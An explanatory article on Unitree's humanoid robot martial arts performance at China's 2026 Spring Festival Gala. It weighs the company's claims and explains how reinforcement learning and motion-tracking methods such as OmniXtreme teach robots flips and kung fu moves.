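# Unitree's Humanoid Robot Kung Fu Performance at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala

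## The gala, the company and the robots

On 16 February 2026, the eve of the Lunar New Year, humanoid robots and children performed a martial arts act called Wu BOT ("wu" is Chinese for "martial"). China Media Group, the state broadcaster, showed it live in its Spring Festival Gala. The robots came from Unitree, a company in the eastern city of Hangzhou. BusinessWorld (2026), carrying a Reuters report, described over a dozen robots waving swords, poles and nunchucks close to the children. In *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), a press release issued the next day, Unitree called the act the "world's first fully autonomous humanoid robot cluster martial arts performance", adding "with quick cluster movement". Unitree uses "cluster" to mean a group of robots that one system schedules and keeps in time. CGTN's *Cyber kung fu show at Chinese New Year Gala* (2026) repeated the claim almost word for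 word, but it is not independent support, because CGTN is the international channel of China Media Group, which produced the show and had Unitree as its official robot partner.

### The gala and its audience

The gala has aired every Lunar New Year's Eve since 1983. Many people still call it the CCTV gala, after its broadcaster's television arm. It is a variety show of songs, dances, comedy skits and traditional opera, with official messages in between, and families have it on while they cook, eat and talk. According to The Space Review's *Gala time! The Chinese New Year narratives of the space program*, the show typically runs four hours and dominates the evening in hundreds of millions of homes. Reuters compared its place in Chinese life to that of the Super Bowl in the United States.

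In 2026 the main stage was in Beijing, and the broadcast cut to performances in Harbin, Hefei, Yiwu and Yibin, according to CCTV+'s *China-Spring Festival Gala/Opening* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* that the American singer John Legend and the Irish group Westlife sang, and that performers from five schools of Chinese opera shared an act. Unitree was one of four Chinese companies that had signed deals to show their robots, according to Caixin's *Robots Take the Stage at China's Spring Festival Gala* (2026). Four humanoids from Noetix appeared in a comedy skit, and MagicLab's robots danced to a song called "We Are Made in China". The fourth company was Galbot.

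The official audience figures for the 2026 gala differ by a factor of about seventy because they measure different things. Press reports often quote the largest figure without saying what it covers.

CGTN (2026) reported that an average of 325 million people were watching or listening in any one minute, with a peak above 400 million. This average is the closest figure to an audience in the ordinary sense. Chen reported a reach of 677 million viewers across all platforms by midnight, which presumably includes people who watched for only a few minutes. CGTN also reported that 79.29 percent of the national live television audience had the gala on. That was the highest share in 13 years, but it doesn't measure how many people had a television on.

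The gala drew 23.063 billion views within China across all media by eight o'clock the next morning. A person who watched five clips counted as five views, and the total is more than sixteen views for every inhabitant of the country. The corresponding figure a year earlier was 16.8 billion, according to CGTN's *CMG's 2025 Spring Festival Gala breaks records with 16.8 bln global views* (2025). CGTN also reported that content about AI and humanoid robots drew 20.99 percent of "total attention" in 2026, a 5.4-fold increase, but did not define attention.

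All these numbers come from the broadcaster or its sister outlets, and some in circulation are hard to believe. The Space Review credits the 2018 gala with over one billion *simultaneous* viewers, more than twice the official peak for 2026. That figure more likely counts everyone who saw any part of the show. Still, even the smallest official figure, 325 million, is close to the population of the United States.

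### From robot dogs to humanoids

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, when he was about 26. As a master's student in Shanghai, he had built a four-legged robot for his thesis on a budget of around 20,000 yuan (some $3,000). Buyers and investors took an interest in it, so he left his job at the drone maker DJI after two months. In its first years, the company made almost only robot dogs.

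Unitree stood out for its low prices. When it released the Go1 robot dog in 2021, IEEE Spectrum was struck by the $2,700 price of the basic version, which could follow a person and avoid obstacles. The Go1 Edu, a version for education and research, cost $8,500. Unitree later sold its humanoids the same way, with a cheap basic model that draws attention and a more expensive one that laboratories can program.

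Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, appeared in August 2023. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that four-legged robots brought in 75.78 percent of revenue that year and humanoids 1.88 percent, while in 2025 humanoids brought in 51.78 percent, or 868 million yuan. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, more than any other company in the world. Caixin (2026) called the shift to humanoids a "rapid and profitable pivot". The company's shares were due to start trading in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, as Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reported the day before.

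Wu BOT was Unitree's third appearance at the gala. In 2021 the company sent a four-legged robot dressed as an ox for the Year of the Ox, and in 2025 it sent 16 full-size humanoids, which danced with handkerchiefs.

### The G1 and the H2

Two models performed in Beijing. The small G1 did most of the fighting, and the full-size H2 came on at the end as a "Sword Grandmaster" and saluted the audience hand in hand with a young martial artist. An H2 also played the Monkey King, a hero of Chinese legend, at the Yiwu venue.

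Robot makers describe such machines by their *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent ways their parts can move. A human elbow has one because it only bends, while a shoulder has three because it can lift the arm forward, lift it sideways and twist it. In these robots, each degree of freedom has its own motor and counts as one joint, so a robot's "shoulder" is several joints in a row, and the number of joints equals the number of degrees of freedom.

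The figures below are from Unitree's product pages for the G1 and H2, except the H2's price, which is from Unitree's online shop. The H2 was out of stock there in August 2026.

| | G1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 132 cm | 182 cm |
| Weight with battery | about 35 kg | about 70 kg |
| Joints | 23 (up to 43 in the EDU version) | 31 |
| Sensors facing outward | depth camera and 3D LiDAR | wide-angle binocular camera |
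| Battery life | about 2 hours | about 3 hours |
| Price before tax and shipping | from $13,500 | $29,900 |

A depth camera records how far away each point in its picture is. LiDAR measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, and a 3D LiDAR sweeps the pulses around to map its surroundings. The H2's binocular camera has two lenses set apart like eyes.

The basic G1 has 23 joints, with six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. Its hands have no joints, so it cannot grip anything. The EDU version reaches 43 with two more joints at the waist, two in each wrist and seven in each three-fingered hand. Hands can account for most of a humanoid's joints. The humanoid for researchers that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, presented in June 2026 had 31 degrees of freedom in the body and 25 in each hand, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics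 on robotics system* (2026).

The G1s on stage gripped and swapped weapons with newly developed hands, so they were not the basic $13,500 model, and multiplying that price by the number of robots would understate their cost. A purchase record at MIT is a better guide to the price of a well-equipped G1. It shows a December 2025 quote of $60,000 for a G1 EDU with three-fingered hands. Unitree's press release gives neither a joint count nor a price for the robots it used.

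### How such a robot moves

A two-legged robot needs constant small corrections at the ankles, knees and hips to stay upright. Engineers call the program that computes them a *policy*. In robots like these, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters are set during training. Many times a second, it takes in sensor readings, such as the angle of every joint and the tilt of the trunk, and outputs a command for each motor.

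For the robot to perform kung fu and not just stay upright, the policy needs a *reference motion*, a recorded or designed movement that specifies where the limbs should be at each moment. The robot can't copy it exactly, because its legs have different proportions and its feet may land slightly off, so the policy has to stay close to the reference while keeping the robot balanced. This is called *motion tracking*.

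*Reinforcement learning* sets the network's numbers through trial and error. A score rewards good results, and behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely, much as someone replaying a video game level keeps doing whatever raised the score. Most of the training takes place in simulation, on a computer model of the robot, where falls cause no damage and an hour of practice takes far less than an hour. Reinforcement learning gave the G1 its ability to climb stairs, avoid obstacles and jump, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. The method's weakness is that no simulation exactly matches real motors and floors. Engineers call the resulting difference in behaviour the *sim-to-real gap*.

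A robot can perform every move correctly and still end up in the wrong place, so it needs *localization*, a running estimate of where it is on the stage. It can make this estimate by adding up its movements from *proprioception*, the sensing of its own joints, orientation and motion, but small errors accumulate into *drift*. The same happens to a person who crosses a dark bedroom by counting steps, until a hand touches the wardrobe. A robot also needs an outside reference to correct its estimate, and Unitree says that its gala robots combined proprioception with LiDAR for this purpose.

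The last term is *teleoperation*, which means a person controls a robot's movements from a distance, as with a radio-controlled car. Both the G1 and the H2 come with a hand-held controller, so a person may be steering the robot even when it balances by itself. This does not show that anyone used a controller during the act.

### Controlling a body and deciding what to do

When an operator pushes the stick forward and a G1 walks across the room, the operator decides where it goes. The policy computes how a dozen leg joints must move to get it there without a fall, which no human could do by hand at that speed. Controlling the body and deciding what it should do are separate problems. A machine can be very good at one and have no ability at all in the other, as with a chess program that chooses excellent moves but cannot physically move the pieces.

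In a stage act, people can decide most things weeks ahead, including which stroke the robot makes, on which beat and at which spot. The robot then has to carry out those decisions, which is still hard when the move is a backflip. Clearing a table after dinner takes slow, unimpressive movements, but nobody has recorded them in advance for that particular arrangement of plates. The robot has to work out what is rubbish, what to lift first and what to do with a glass that is still half full.

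Chinese robot companies call the two abilities the "cerebellum", after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement, and the "brain". The industry news site Gasgoo, in *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*, wrote that Unitree clearly led in motion control and that the race over the "brain" was only heating up. Georg Stieler, a technology consultant whom Reuters interviewed after the gala, used the terms more loosely. He took the robots' impressive motion control as a sign of Unitree's focus on robot "brains", the software for fine tasks in real factories. Gasgoo's division is safer, because a sword routine is strong evidence about balance, speed and coordination but includes almost nothing that would test whether the same robot could sort a box of unfamiliar parts.

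The same distinction applies to the word "autonomous." A robot that recovers its footing without an operator's help controls its body autonomously, even if a choreographer has fixed every step.

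## What the robots did on stage, compared with the 2025 dance

In Wu BOT, small robots and children trained and fought side by side. The children came from the Tagou martial arts school in Henan, the province of the Shaolin Temple. ICCSD's *Behind the Viral Human-Robot Martial Arts Performance* (2026), a digest of Chinese state media coverage, reports that there were more than 80 of them. In Deep News' *Innovations Behind the Spring Festival Gala's Robot Performers Unveiled by Founder* (2026), Chi Yuhan, the director of the gala's technical arts team, says the act grew out of the idea of a martial arts school of the future, where robots would be the children's "fellow disciples".

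### The act from start to finish

The act began with slow, graceful forms, became faster and more athletic, and then moved on to weapons, according to *Kung Fu robots deliver 'knockout' performance at Spring Festival Gala* (2026), the text CCTV+ released with a clip that evening. Other accounts place the drunken boxing in the later part and the H2's sword routine at the end. They mostly list the vaults, flips and spins without giving their order.

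The robots did a group backflip near the start. In *The Kung Fu of Machines*, Xiong cites a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu who studied the footage and noticed that the robots jumped together, landed at different moments, and were in unison again by the next move. Xiong takes this as a sign that each robot checked how far the others had got. That's possible, but it would look the same if each robot regained its own balance and all of them began the next move on the same beat.

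Between fights, the robots ran to new positions. Pupils and robots sparred with staffs, and the robots also caught and twirled them. To catch a staff, the robot has to grab it, straighten it and grip it within one second, Wan Shanlin of Unitree's marketing department said in CCTV+'s *Martial arts show at CMG Gala showcases China's cutting-edge robotic technologies* (2026).

At one point, pupils dived past the robots' staffs. A robot in the front row lowered the tip of its staff faster and further than a robot behind it, just as the pupil in front dived low and lost his balance. Xiong says this "proves" that the robots understood the purpose of each move and knew how to rescue one that went wrong. This is thin evidence, because the choreography may have set different heights for the two rows, or the two staffs may just have moved a little differently. ICCSD also says the robots tracked the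 pupils' staffs, which it describes as soft. CGTN makes the more modest claim that the robots kept a stable grip on a weapon while a person pushed or pulled on it.

The robots also swung nunchucks, two short sticks joined by a cord or chain. Several of the acrobatic moves came from outside kung fu. The robots vaulted over tables one after another, as in parkour. They did three backflips in a row on one leg, which is harder than on two because one leg has to supply the whole push and take the landing. A robot also took two steps up a wall and backflipped off it. For the highest flips, a launch platform threw the robots into the air.

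The Airflare is a breakdancing move in which the dancer circles upside down with the legs in the air, shifting the weight from hand to hand. Unitree counted seven and a half turns. This was probably Xiong's favourite passage, which he likens to a gymnast's work on a pommel horse. He points out that the robots supported themselves on wrists bent in a way no human wrist can.

Drunken boxing is a style of kung fu that imitates a drunk's swaying. In this part, the robots did side flips, fell backwards and sprang from their backs to their feet (a kip-up). Then the H2 came on for its sword routine and the closing salute. There is no account of the H2 doing a flip in Beijing.

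### The fall in the drunken boxing

During a mock duel with the pupils, one robot collapsed to the floor and then sprang up again. When the Chinese business outlet 36Kr asked Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, that night whether this was an accident, he answered, "It was part of the storyline." He added that the act needed some humour and that drunken boxing has a feeling of almost falling. These answers are from the English version of Cheng Zi's interview, *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*

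Chi told the state broadcaster that a robot had fallen over in rehearsal, and that footage of the fall inspired the team to write a drunken one into the choreography. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) gives the interview in English. Wang and Chi both stood to benefit from presenting a fall as intended, but their accounts agree, and the fall suits the style so well that there is little reason to doubt them.

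Reuters saw the drunken boxing as a display of "fault recovery", a robot's ability to get up after a fall. A scripted fall is only partial evidence of that, because the robot lands in roughly the same posture as in practice and engineers can prepare the movement that brings it back up. After an accidental fall, it may lie in any posture, perhaps with a broken part. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) describes such an accident in October 2026, when a new Unitree model, the H2-X, missed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg.

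### The "world firsts"

Unitree claimed seven world firsts for the act. Five are single stunts: the run of table vaults, the launched flip, the consecutive single-leg flips, the two-step wall backflip and the Airflare of seven and a half turns. The other two are the group's high-speed movement around the stage and its "fully autonomous" performance as a whole.

All seven claims come from Unitree. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) and Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026) attribute their lists to the company. *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活* (Chen, Yang and Ma, 2026), a Global Times report in Chinese, attributes its list to a Unitree technician. CGTN presented the five stunts as fact. None of these reports names anyone outside the company who compared the moves with those of earlier robots.

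Anyone can confirm the moves by watching the footage and counting the turns, but the footage can't show that no robot had done the same before. Unitree's claims to be first are also narrow. It claimed the first humanoid backflip off a wall after two steps, not the first humanoid backflip, and a description with enough conditions will often fit only one robot.

The height of the launched flip is less certain than the number of turns. Unitree's press release gives a maximum of over 3 metres, while Wang told the state broadcaster that the robots could jump "two to three meters high". Neither Unitree nor Wang specified which part of the robot reached the stated height. If the head of an upright G1 is 3 metres above the floor, its feet are at about 1.7 metres.

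### How many robots performed

Wang told 36Kr that 24 G1s took part. Other counts include "over a dozen" (Reuters), "more than twenty" (Geopolitechs), 26 (ICCSD) and "dozens" (Unitree's press release).

Most of these counts are compatible. Twenty-four fits both "over a dozen" and "two dozen". "Dozens" may come partly from translation, because the Unitree technician whom Chen and colleagues interviewed used a Chinese expression for "several tens", which English reports usually translate as "dozens". ICCSD's 26 is harder to explain. Adding the H2 brings Wang's figure to 25, and the remaining robot could be a second H2, a reserve or a mistake. Wang's 24 is the best figure for the G1s because he gave an exact number for that model and was in a position to know it.

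### The Monkey King in Yiwu, and what was live

The H2 in Yiwu, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, wore the Monkey King's heavy armour and carried a golden cudgel. It stood on the "somersault cloud" that the Monkey King rides in the legend. Unitree's B2W robot dogs played the cloud. According to Unitree, the robot moved through streets and alleys, came down from the sky and landed at a theatre. Zhoushan Evening News (2026) reported that the armour came from the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* and that the actor Zhang Ruoyun appeared with the robot.

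The producers recorded at least part of the Yiwu segment weeks earlier. Liu Jiabo, a local cultural envoy who appeared in the segment, told the same newspaper about filming on 24 January and returning for more shots on 5 February. He did not mention the robot, but the scene moves from alleys to the sky to a theatre, which looks like edited film, so the Monkey King was probably recorded too.

The Beijing act was most likely live. CCTV+'s *China-Spring Festival Gala/Robots* (2026) places the martial arts in "the live television broadcast", and Wang met 36Kr shortly before midnight, having just come from the gala while it was still on air. This evidence is not conclusive, because the first statement comes from the broadcaster and Wang's presence at the gala doesn't show what was on screen. The broadcaster's clips are dated 16 February, but that doesn't show the act was live. CCTV+'s *Spring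 Festival Gala shines spotlight on Yiwu as key int'l trading hub* (2026) gives the same date for its Yiwu shots, although some of that segment was weeks old by then. A live act can also include a few recorded shots, and no published account rules this out for Wu BOT.

### From handkerchiefs to staffs

Balancing was much easier in Unitree's 2021 gala appearance, because a robot dog in an ox costume stands on four legs. In *盘点宇树背后的“赢家” 早期投资人回报数百倍* (2026), a Chinese article about Unitree's early backers, the investor Zhao Nan recalled finding a team of fewer than twenty people on a first visit to the company around 2020.

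Unitree's humanoids first performed at the gala in January 2025, in a dance called Yang BOT. The film director Zhang Yimou created it with Unitree and an arts institute from Xinjiang, according to TechNode (2025). H1 robots in floral vests spun red handkerchiefs and danced the yangko, a folk dance from northern China, in time with human dancers. Viewers loved it, but the robots were slow and rather stiff. Chen and colleagues' report describes their movement with a Chinese word for the tottering of very old people.

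| | Yang BOT (2025) | Wu BOT (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 16 full-size H1s | 24 small G1s and a full-size H2 |
| Movement between positions | slow walking, no published speed | running, at up to 4 metres per second according to Unitree |
| Hands | handkerchiefs attached to the hands, according to Xiong | newly developed hands that grip |
| Props | handkerchiefs | staffs, nunchucks, swords, tables |
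| Contact with people | dancing alongside them | staff sparring with pupils, and the H2 taking a pupil's hand |
| Kinds of move | dance steps, handkerchief spinning, simple changes of formation | kung fu forms, flips, vaults, spins, a fall and recovery |

Unitree changed the model as well as the programme, so the wide gap between the two acts doesn't measure one year's progress on the same machine. A small, light body is easier to flip because weight grows faster than strength as a body gets bigger, which is partly why top gymnasts tend to be short. A fairer comparison is between the H1s and the H2, which is also full-size and performed a sword routine without acrobatics in Beijing. The new hands and the fast running in formation are improvements that the change of size does not explain.

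### Was the running really five to ten times faster?

Wang estimated that the robots moved to their positions "roughly five to 10 times faster than last year". This is hard to check because the robots' speed is not firmly established for either year.

For 2026, Unitree gives a top speed of 4 metres per second, while International Business Times' *China's Humanoid Robots Steal Spotlight with Dazzling Kung Fu Performance* (2026) gives 3 without citing a source. Both could be right, because Wang said only that the robots "can run" at up to 4 metres per second, and they may not have needed that speed on the night. Four metres per second is 14.4 kilometres an hour, the pace of an amateur who runs ten kilometres in just under 42 minutes. That was fast for a group of humanoids, but by August 2026 Unitree had shown a single robot running at 12.66 metres per second, as Yicai reported.

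The only description of the H1s' speed in 2025 is "walking slowly". If 4 metres per second is five to ten times faster, as Wang estimates, the H1s moved at 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second. That is slower than the usual human walking pace of about 1.3 metres per second and fits the description, so Wang's estimate is plausible as a comparison of top speeds.

The increase in top speed probably overstates how much faster the group changed formation. A robot has to start from rest and stop on its mark, so on a short run it may never reach its top speed. If it gains and loses speed at 2 metres per second every second, which is an assumption and not a published figure, a 6-metre run takes about 3.5 seconds. At 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second, the same run takes 7.5 to 15 seconds, so the new robots would be roughly two to four times as fast. Over 15 metres, they would be about three to six and a half times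 as fast. *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala* (Cheng Yu, 2026), a China Daily report, paraphrases Wang as saying that "overall positioning speed" had improved five- to ten-fold. On these numbers, that claim goes further than the top speeds support.

### Preparation from November to February

Work on the act began in November 2025, a little over three months before the broadcast. Wang did not want another dance, which he told 36Kr "wouldn't be much of a challenge." Unitree and the gala's directors collected martial arts techniques from around the world, had the robots learn them, and picked dozens of the best for the show. Wang said choosing the moves, arranging the story and fine-tuning took the most time.

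More than a month before the first rehearsal, the technical team surveyed the 600-square-metre stage and built a three-dimensional model of it. Zhoushan Evening News reports that the floor had 154 one-metre modules, which rose and sank under computer control during the show. Lian Yingying, a member of Unitree's team, told the state broadcaster that her colleagues had to fit the robots' movements to the music, the pupils and the moving floor, sometimes adjusting the timing by a tenth of a second. The surface was also slippery glass, according to Xiong, so the robots wore non-slip shoes.

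The team made some stunts harder during preparation. At first, a robot could take only one step on the wall before its backflip. The team found this too easy and worked on it for a long time, until the robot could take two steps and jump higher. ICCSD reports that the somersaults went through more than 300 iterations, but doesn't explain whether these were new versions of the movement or practice runs on the real robots. A robot's fall during rehearsal inspired the drunken boxing.

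The pupils needed time too. On 28 January, the state broadcaster filmed Fu Liyuan, an eleven-year-old pupil, training with a robot. Fu first watched a robot's routine from a distance. The next time, Fu performed in step with it from a little way off, and only later moved closer. Fu compared sparring with the robots to training with older pupils.

Caixin's *China’s Robot-Makers Rush to Clinch Spring Festival Gala Spotlight* (2026), published six days before the show, described gruelling rehearsal schedules and invasive background checks for staff at the four robot makers. Unitree's robots trained in a film and television studio complex in Beijing's Daxing district. Wang said there on the night of the gala that, besides recording human movements and teaching them to the robots, the work had required many fine adjustments to join the moves together and match them to the music and the children.

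## How a robot learns a martial arts move

Unitree is not known to have published a technical account of the controller that moved its robots at the gala. In its press release, Unitree wrote only that its team "fine-tuned pre-trained general control models" so that the robots could adjust their positions in the middle of martial arts moves. Such a model is a policy that can already follow many kinds of movement. Fine-tuning trains it further for a narrower purpose, in this case presumably the gala routine. The company did not describe the model's size, its training data or the amount of practice in simulation.

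The closest public description of such a method came out in the same month. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a single trained policy that performs flips, breakdancing and martial arts kicks on a real G1. One of the paper's ten authors is Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing (not the first author, Yunshen Wang). The paper is good evidence of what Unitree and its partners could do in early 2026, but it doesn't mention the gala, so it is only a rough guide to what ran on stage.

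OmniXtreme builds on a training procedure that many laboratories share, and a single backflip is enough to show how that procedure works.

### From a person to a reference motion

A robot's backflip starts with a recording of a person doing one. In a motion-capture studio, cameras track markers on the performer's body. A suit with inertial sensors also works outside the studio, but it records the body's position and the moment a foot touches the ground less accurately.

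Ordinary video is cheaper than either. For *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 197 training videos of national-level martial artists, cut them into 1,726 clips and used software to estimate the athlete's pose in every frame. One clip shows a backflip.

Such software handles jumps badly. The reconstructed body hangs in the air longer than gravity allows, or its feet sink into the floor on landing, and no robot can copy that. Lei and colleagues therefore replace the descent with a parabola. The hips must be ½*gt*² lower *t* seconds after the top of the jump, which is 20 cm after 0.2 seconds and 44 cm after 0.3 seconds. Some earlier projects discarded flawed jumps and lost their most athletic material. The repair still requires a person to check moments when contact with the ground is ambiguous.

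Next, the movement has to fit the G1's smaller, differently proportioned body, a step engineers call *retargeting*. For every frame, software looks for the joint angles that bring the robot closest to the athlete's pose. Most of the research described here uses a G1 with 29 joints, the EDU version without the joints in its hands. In Lei and colleagues' data, each frame is a row of 36 numbers: three for the robot's position, four for its orientation and 29 for its joint angles. A two-second backflip at 30 frames per second therefore becomes a table of 60 rows, called the reference motion.

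The table gives the path of the body but not the forces that produce it. A human knee and a robot knee need very different torques (turning forces) to produce the same backflip, so the robot can't copy the athlete's torques and has to find its own by practice.

### Practice in simulation

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, published a training method from which all the later work in this section borrows. The policy controls a simulated G1, and at every step the software compares the robot with the reference and awards points. A typical part of the score is

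r = exp(−error² / σ²)

Here, the error is the distance between a body part and its position in the reference, and σ sets how much error is tolerable. Wang and colleagues use σ = 0.3 metres for body positions. A perfect match then scores 1 point, an error of 10 cm scores 0.89, 30 cm scores 0.37 and 60 cm scores 0.02.

In practice, the software averages the squared error over several body parts and adds similar terms for orientation, speed and turning speed. It subtracts points for jerky commands, joints pushed past their limits and unwanted contacts. It also ends an attempt early when the robot strays too far from the target motion. In OmniXtreme's basic training, that happens when the torso, a hand or a foot is more than 25 cm too high or too low. A robot that stays on the ground during the flip therefore loses all the points it could have earned afterwards.

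At the start of training, the robot falls over almost immediately. Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts to correct this, but thousands of simulated robots can practise in parallel. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) ran 8,192 simulated robots on one consumer graphics card for about 25 hours. That is about 3.9 billion control steps, or two and a half years of practice at the robot's normal 50 steps per second.

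The software starts some attempts partway through the motion, because a robot that always began by standing still would rarely get as far as the landing. Liao and colleagues divide the reference into one-second pieces and start more often at those that tend to lead to a failure. With this method, the policies for three long sequences completed them after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training, whereas without it they still failed after 30,000 rounds, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance.

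For a backflip reconstructed from video, the same technique can hinder learning. The robot fails most often in mid-air, where the reference may be physically impossible, so the software keeps starting it in positions where it can't succeed. Lei and colleagues instead start more attempts from frames with little movement, before the take-off or after the landing. In their backflip test, the policy learned to follow the motion noticeably earlier.

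### From a command to a torque

The policy doesn't set the motors' torque directly. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple rule converts the difference between the target and the actual angle into torque:

torque = kp(q_target − q) − kd·q̇

In this formula, q is the joint's current angle and q̇ is its speed. The first part works like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, with kp as its stiffness. The second part works like a damper that resists movement, with kd as its strength.

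For the G1's knee, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use kp = 99.1 and kd = 6.31, with angles in radians and torque in newton-metres. Suppose the knee is 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) short of its target and turning towards it at 2 radians per second. The torque is then 99.1 × 0.5 − 6.31 × 2, or about 37 newton-metres, roughly what a 3.8 kg weight exerts at the end of a horizontal one-metre bar.

During the push-off for a backflip, the knee turns much faster. At 10 radians per second, the same target gives a torque of about −14 newton-metres, so the motor would brake the leg when it should be extending it. To keep pushing, the policy has to set the target much further ahead, perhaps at an angle the knee can't reach. Liao and colleagues deliberately allow this because they use targets to produce torque, not to mark where the joint should stop. They also keep the "springs" fairly soft, since stiff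 ones would amplify sensor noise and make the legs worse at absorbing a landing.

### From simulation to the real robot

A policy trained in only one simulated world may depend on inaccurate details of that simulation, such as the exact grip of the floor. To narrow the sim-to-real gap, engineers vary the simulated physics from one attempt to the next, a technique called *domain randomization*. Wang and colleagues vary the friction of the floor, shift the robot's centre of mass by up to 5 cm, delay its commands by up to 15 milliseconds and push it every one to three seconds. In *Extreme-RGMT*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) also vary the strength of the motors by up to 20 percent. Lei and colleagues even vary gravity, raising it to more than 1.4 times its normal value.

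A policy trained to handle every possible floor and motor may become too cautious for a backflip, so more variation is not always better. Liao and colleagues vary only friction, centre of mass and small errors in the joint angles, and add pushes. They attribute their good results on hardware partly to this limited variation and partly to an accurate model of the robot.

The policy can use only measurements that the real robot will have, such as joint angles and how fast the body is turning. During training, a second network, the *critic*, estimates how many more points an attempt will earn. The critic can use exact positions and speeds from the simulation because the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

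Engineers then load the policy onto the robot. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman did this without further training on hardware, and their G1 walked, crouched and danced. If a move fails, engineers can correct the reference, the score or the simulated physics and train again. The robot's sensing may also cause the failure. Liao and colleagues' robots occasionally failed because their estimate of their own motion had drifted, particularly while getting up from the floor.

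### How OmniXtreme puts many moves into one policy

The procedure works well for one backflip, but a show needs dozens of moves. The obvious approach, training one network on all of them at once, is difficult because a change that improves the cartwheel can make the backflip worse. The network often learns cautious motions that average the moves together, and it fails at the hardest ones.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by using BeyondMimic's method to train a separate expert for each motion. Their library combines LAFAN1, a standard collection of captured movement, with about 60 extreme motions, including handstand walks, kip-ups, spinning sword slashes and several kinds of flip.

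They then train one larger network to imitate all the experts, a process they call *distillation*. The larger network controls the simulated robot, and in every situation the expert for that motion supplies the command it would have given. The experts make few mistakes in their own runs, so a network trained only on those runs would get little practice at recovering from errors such as a bad backflip.

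The large network uses *flow matching*, a technique that turns random noise into a command in several small steps. In training, the software mixes the expert's command, a_expert, with random noise, ε. A number t between 0 and 1 sets the share of noise:

a_t = (1 − t)·a_expert + t·ε

The network v_θ receives this mixture, the value of t and the observation o, which covers the robot's sensor readings, their recent history and the reference motion. From these it has to predict the difference between the noise and the expert's command. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make the average squared error of this prediction as small as possible:

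L(θ) = E‖v_θ(a_t, t, o) − (ε − a_expert)‖²

The E stands for the average over many commands, noise values and values of t. For example, suppose the expert's command for a single joint is 0.4 and the noise is 1.0. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.7 and the correct prediction is 0.6. The trained policy runs without an expert. It starts from noise, then makes a prediction and subtracts a fifth of it, five times. If the noise is again 1.0 and every prediction is correct, each step subtracts 0.12 and the result is 0.4, the command the expert would have given.

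The main reason for this detour is that, in Wang and colleagues' tests, making a flow-matching network larger improved its tracking more than making an ordinary network larger did. The G1's onboard computer is fast enough for the extra computation, since it needs about 10 milliseconds for each command and a new one is due every 20.

### Correcting for real motors

The distilled policy was trained with simplified motors, so Wang and colleagues keep it fixed and train a small second network that adds a correction to each command. This *residual* network is trained by reinforcement learning in a harsher simulation, with small steps in the floor and larger errors in the starting position. The error limit for ending an attempt is also 50% higher, so that the network can learn to recover from larger errors.

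The harsher simulation limits each motor's torque according to its speed. The G1's knee motor can produce up to 111 newton-metres of torque at speeds below 14.5 radians per second. Above that, the limit falls linearly, to about 37 newton-metres at 20 radians per second and zero at 22.7. A robot trained in a simulation that allows the full 111 newton-metres at every speed would learn a push-off that its real legs can't deliver.

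Landing causes a different problem. When the knees bend under the robot's weight, their motors brake the movement and absorb energy, and the surge can trigger the electronics' protection against excessive current. Mechanical power is torque times speed, and it is negative during braking. Wang and colleagues subtract points when a knee absorbs more than 150 watts:

penalty = 10 × ((absorbed power − 150) / 500)²

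When a knee absorbs 400 watts, the policy loses 2.5 points per step, half of the 5 points it can get for perfect tracking. At 1,000 watts the penalty is about 29 points, so training pushes the policy to land more softly, even if it then follows the reference motion less exactly.

### How well OmniXtreme works

Wang and colleagues compared four policies in simulation, all trained on the same data, using networks of matched capacity. The table shows the share of attempts in which the robot stayed close enough to the reference motion throughout a clip of up to ten seconds.

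| Training method | All training motions | Extreme motions only | Unseen motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all motions at once | 82.95% | 79.45% | 85.29% |
| Experts distilled into an ordinary network | 94.91% | 89.22% | 85.95% |
| OmniXtreme without the correction | 97.17% | 95.16% | 89.23% |
| Complete OmniXtreme | 98.54% | 95.64% | 89.54% |

On the extreme motions, using experts and distillation gained about ten percentage points over training on everything at once, and flow matching added another six. The correction for real motors added only half a point, as expected, since it is meant to help on hardware.

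The unseen motions in the last column are mostly walking, turning and simple dancing, yet the complete policy failed at them more often than at the flips it had practised. Its skill depends heavily on which motions were in its training, so a spectacular move is poor evidence that a robot can do an easier one it has never practised.

Wang and colleagues then tried 24 of the extreme motions on a real G1. A trial counted as a success if nobody had to intervene and the robot's safety system did not stop it.

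| Group | Motions | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 53 |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 31 |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Breakdance | 5 | 22 | 19 |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 28 |
| Total | 24 | 157 | 143 (91%) |

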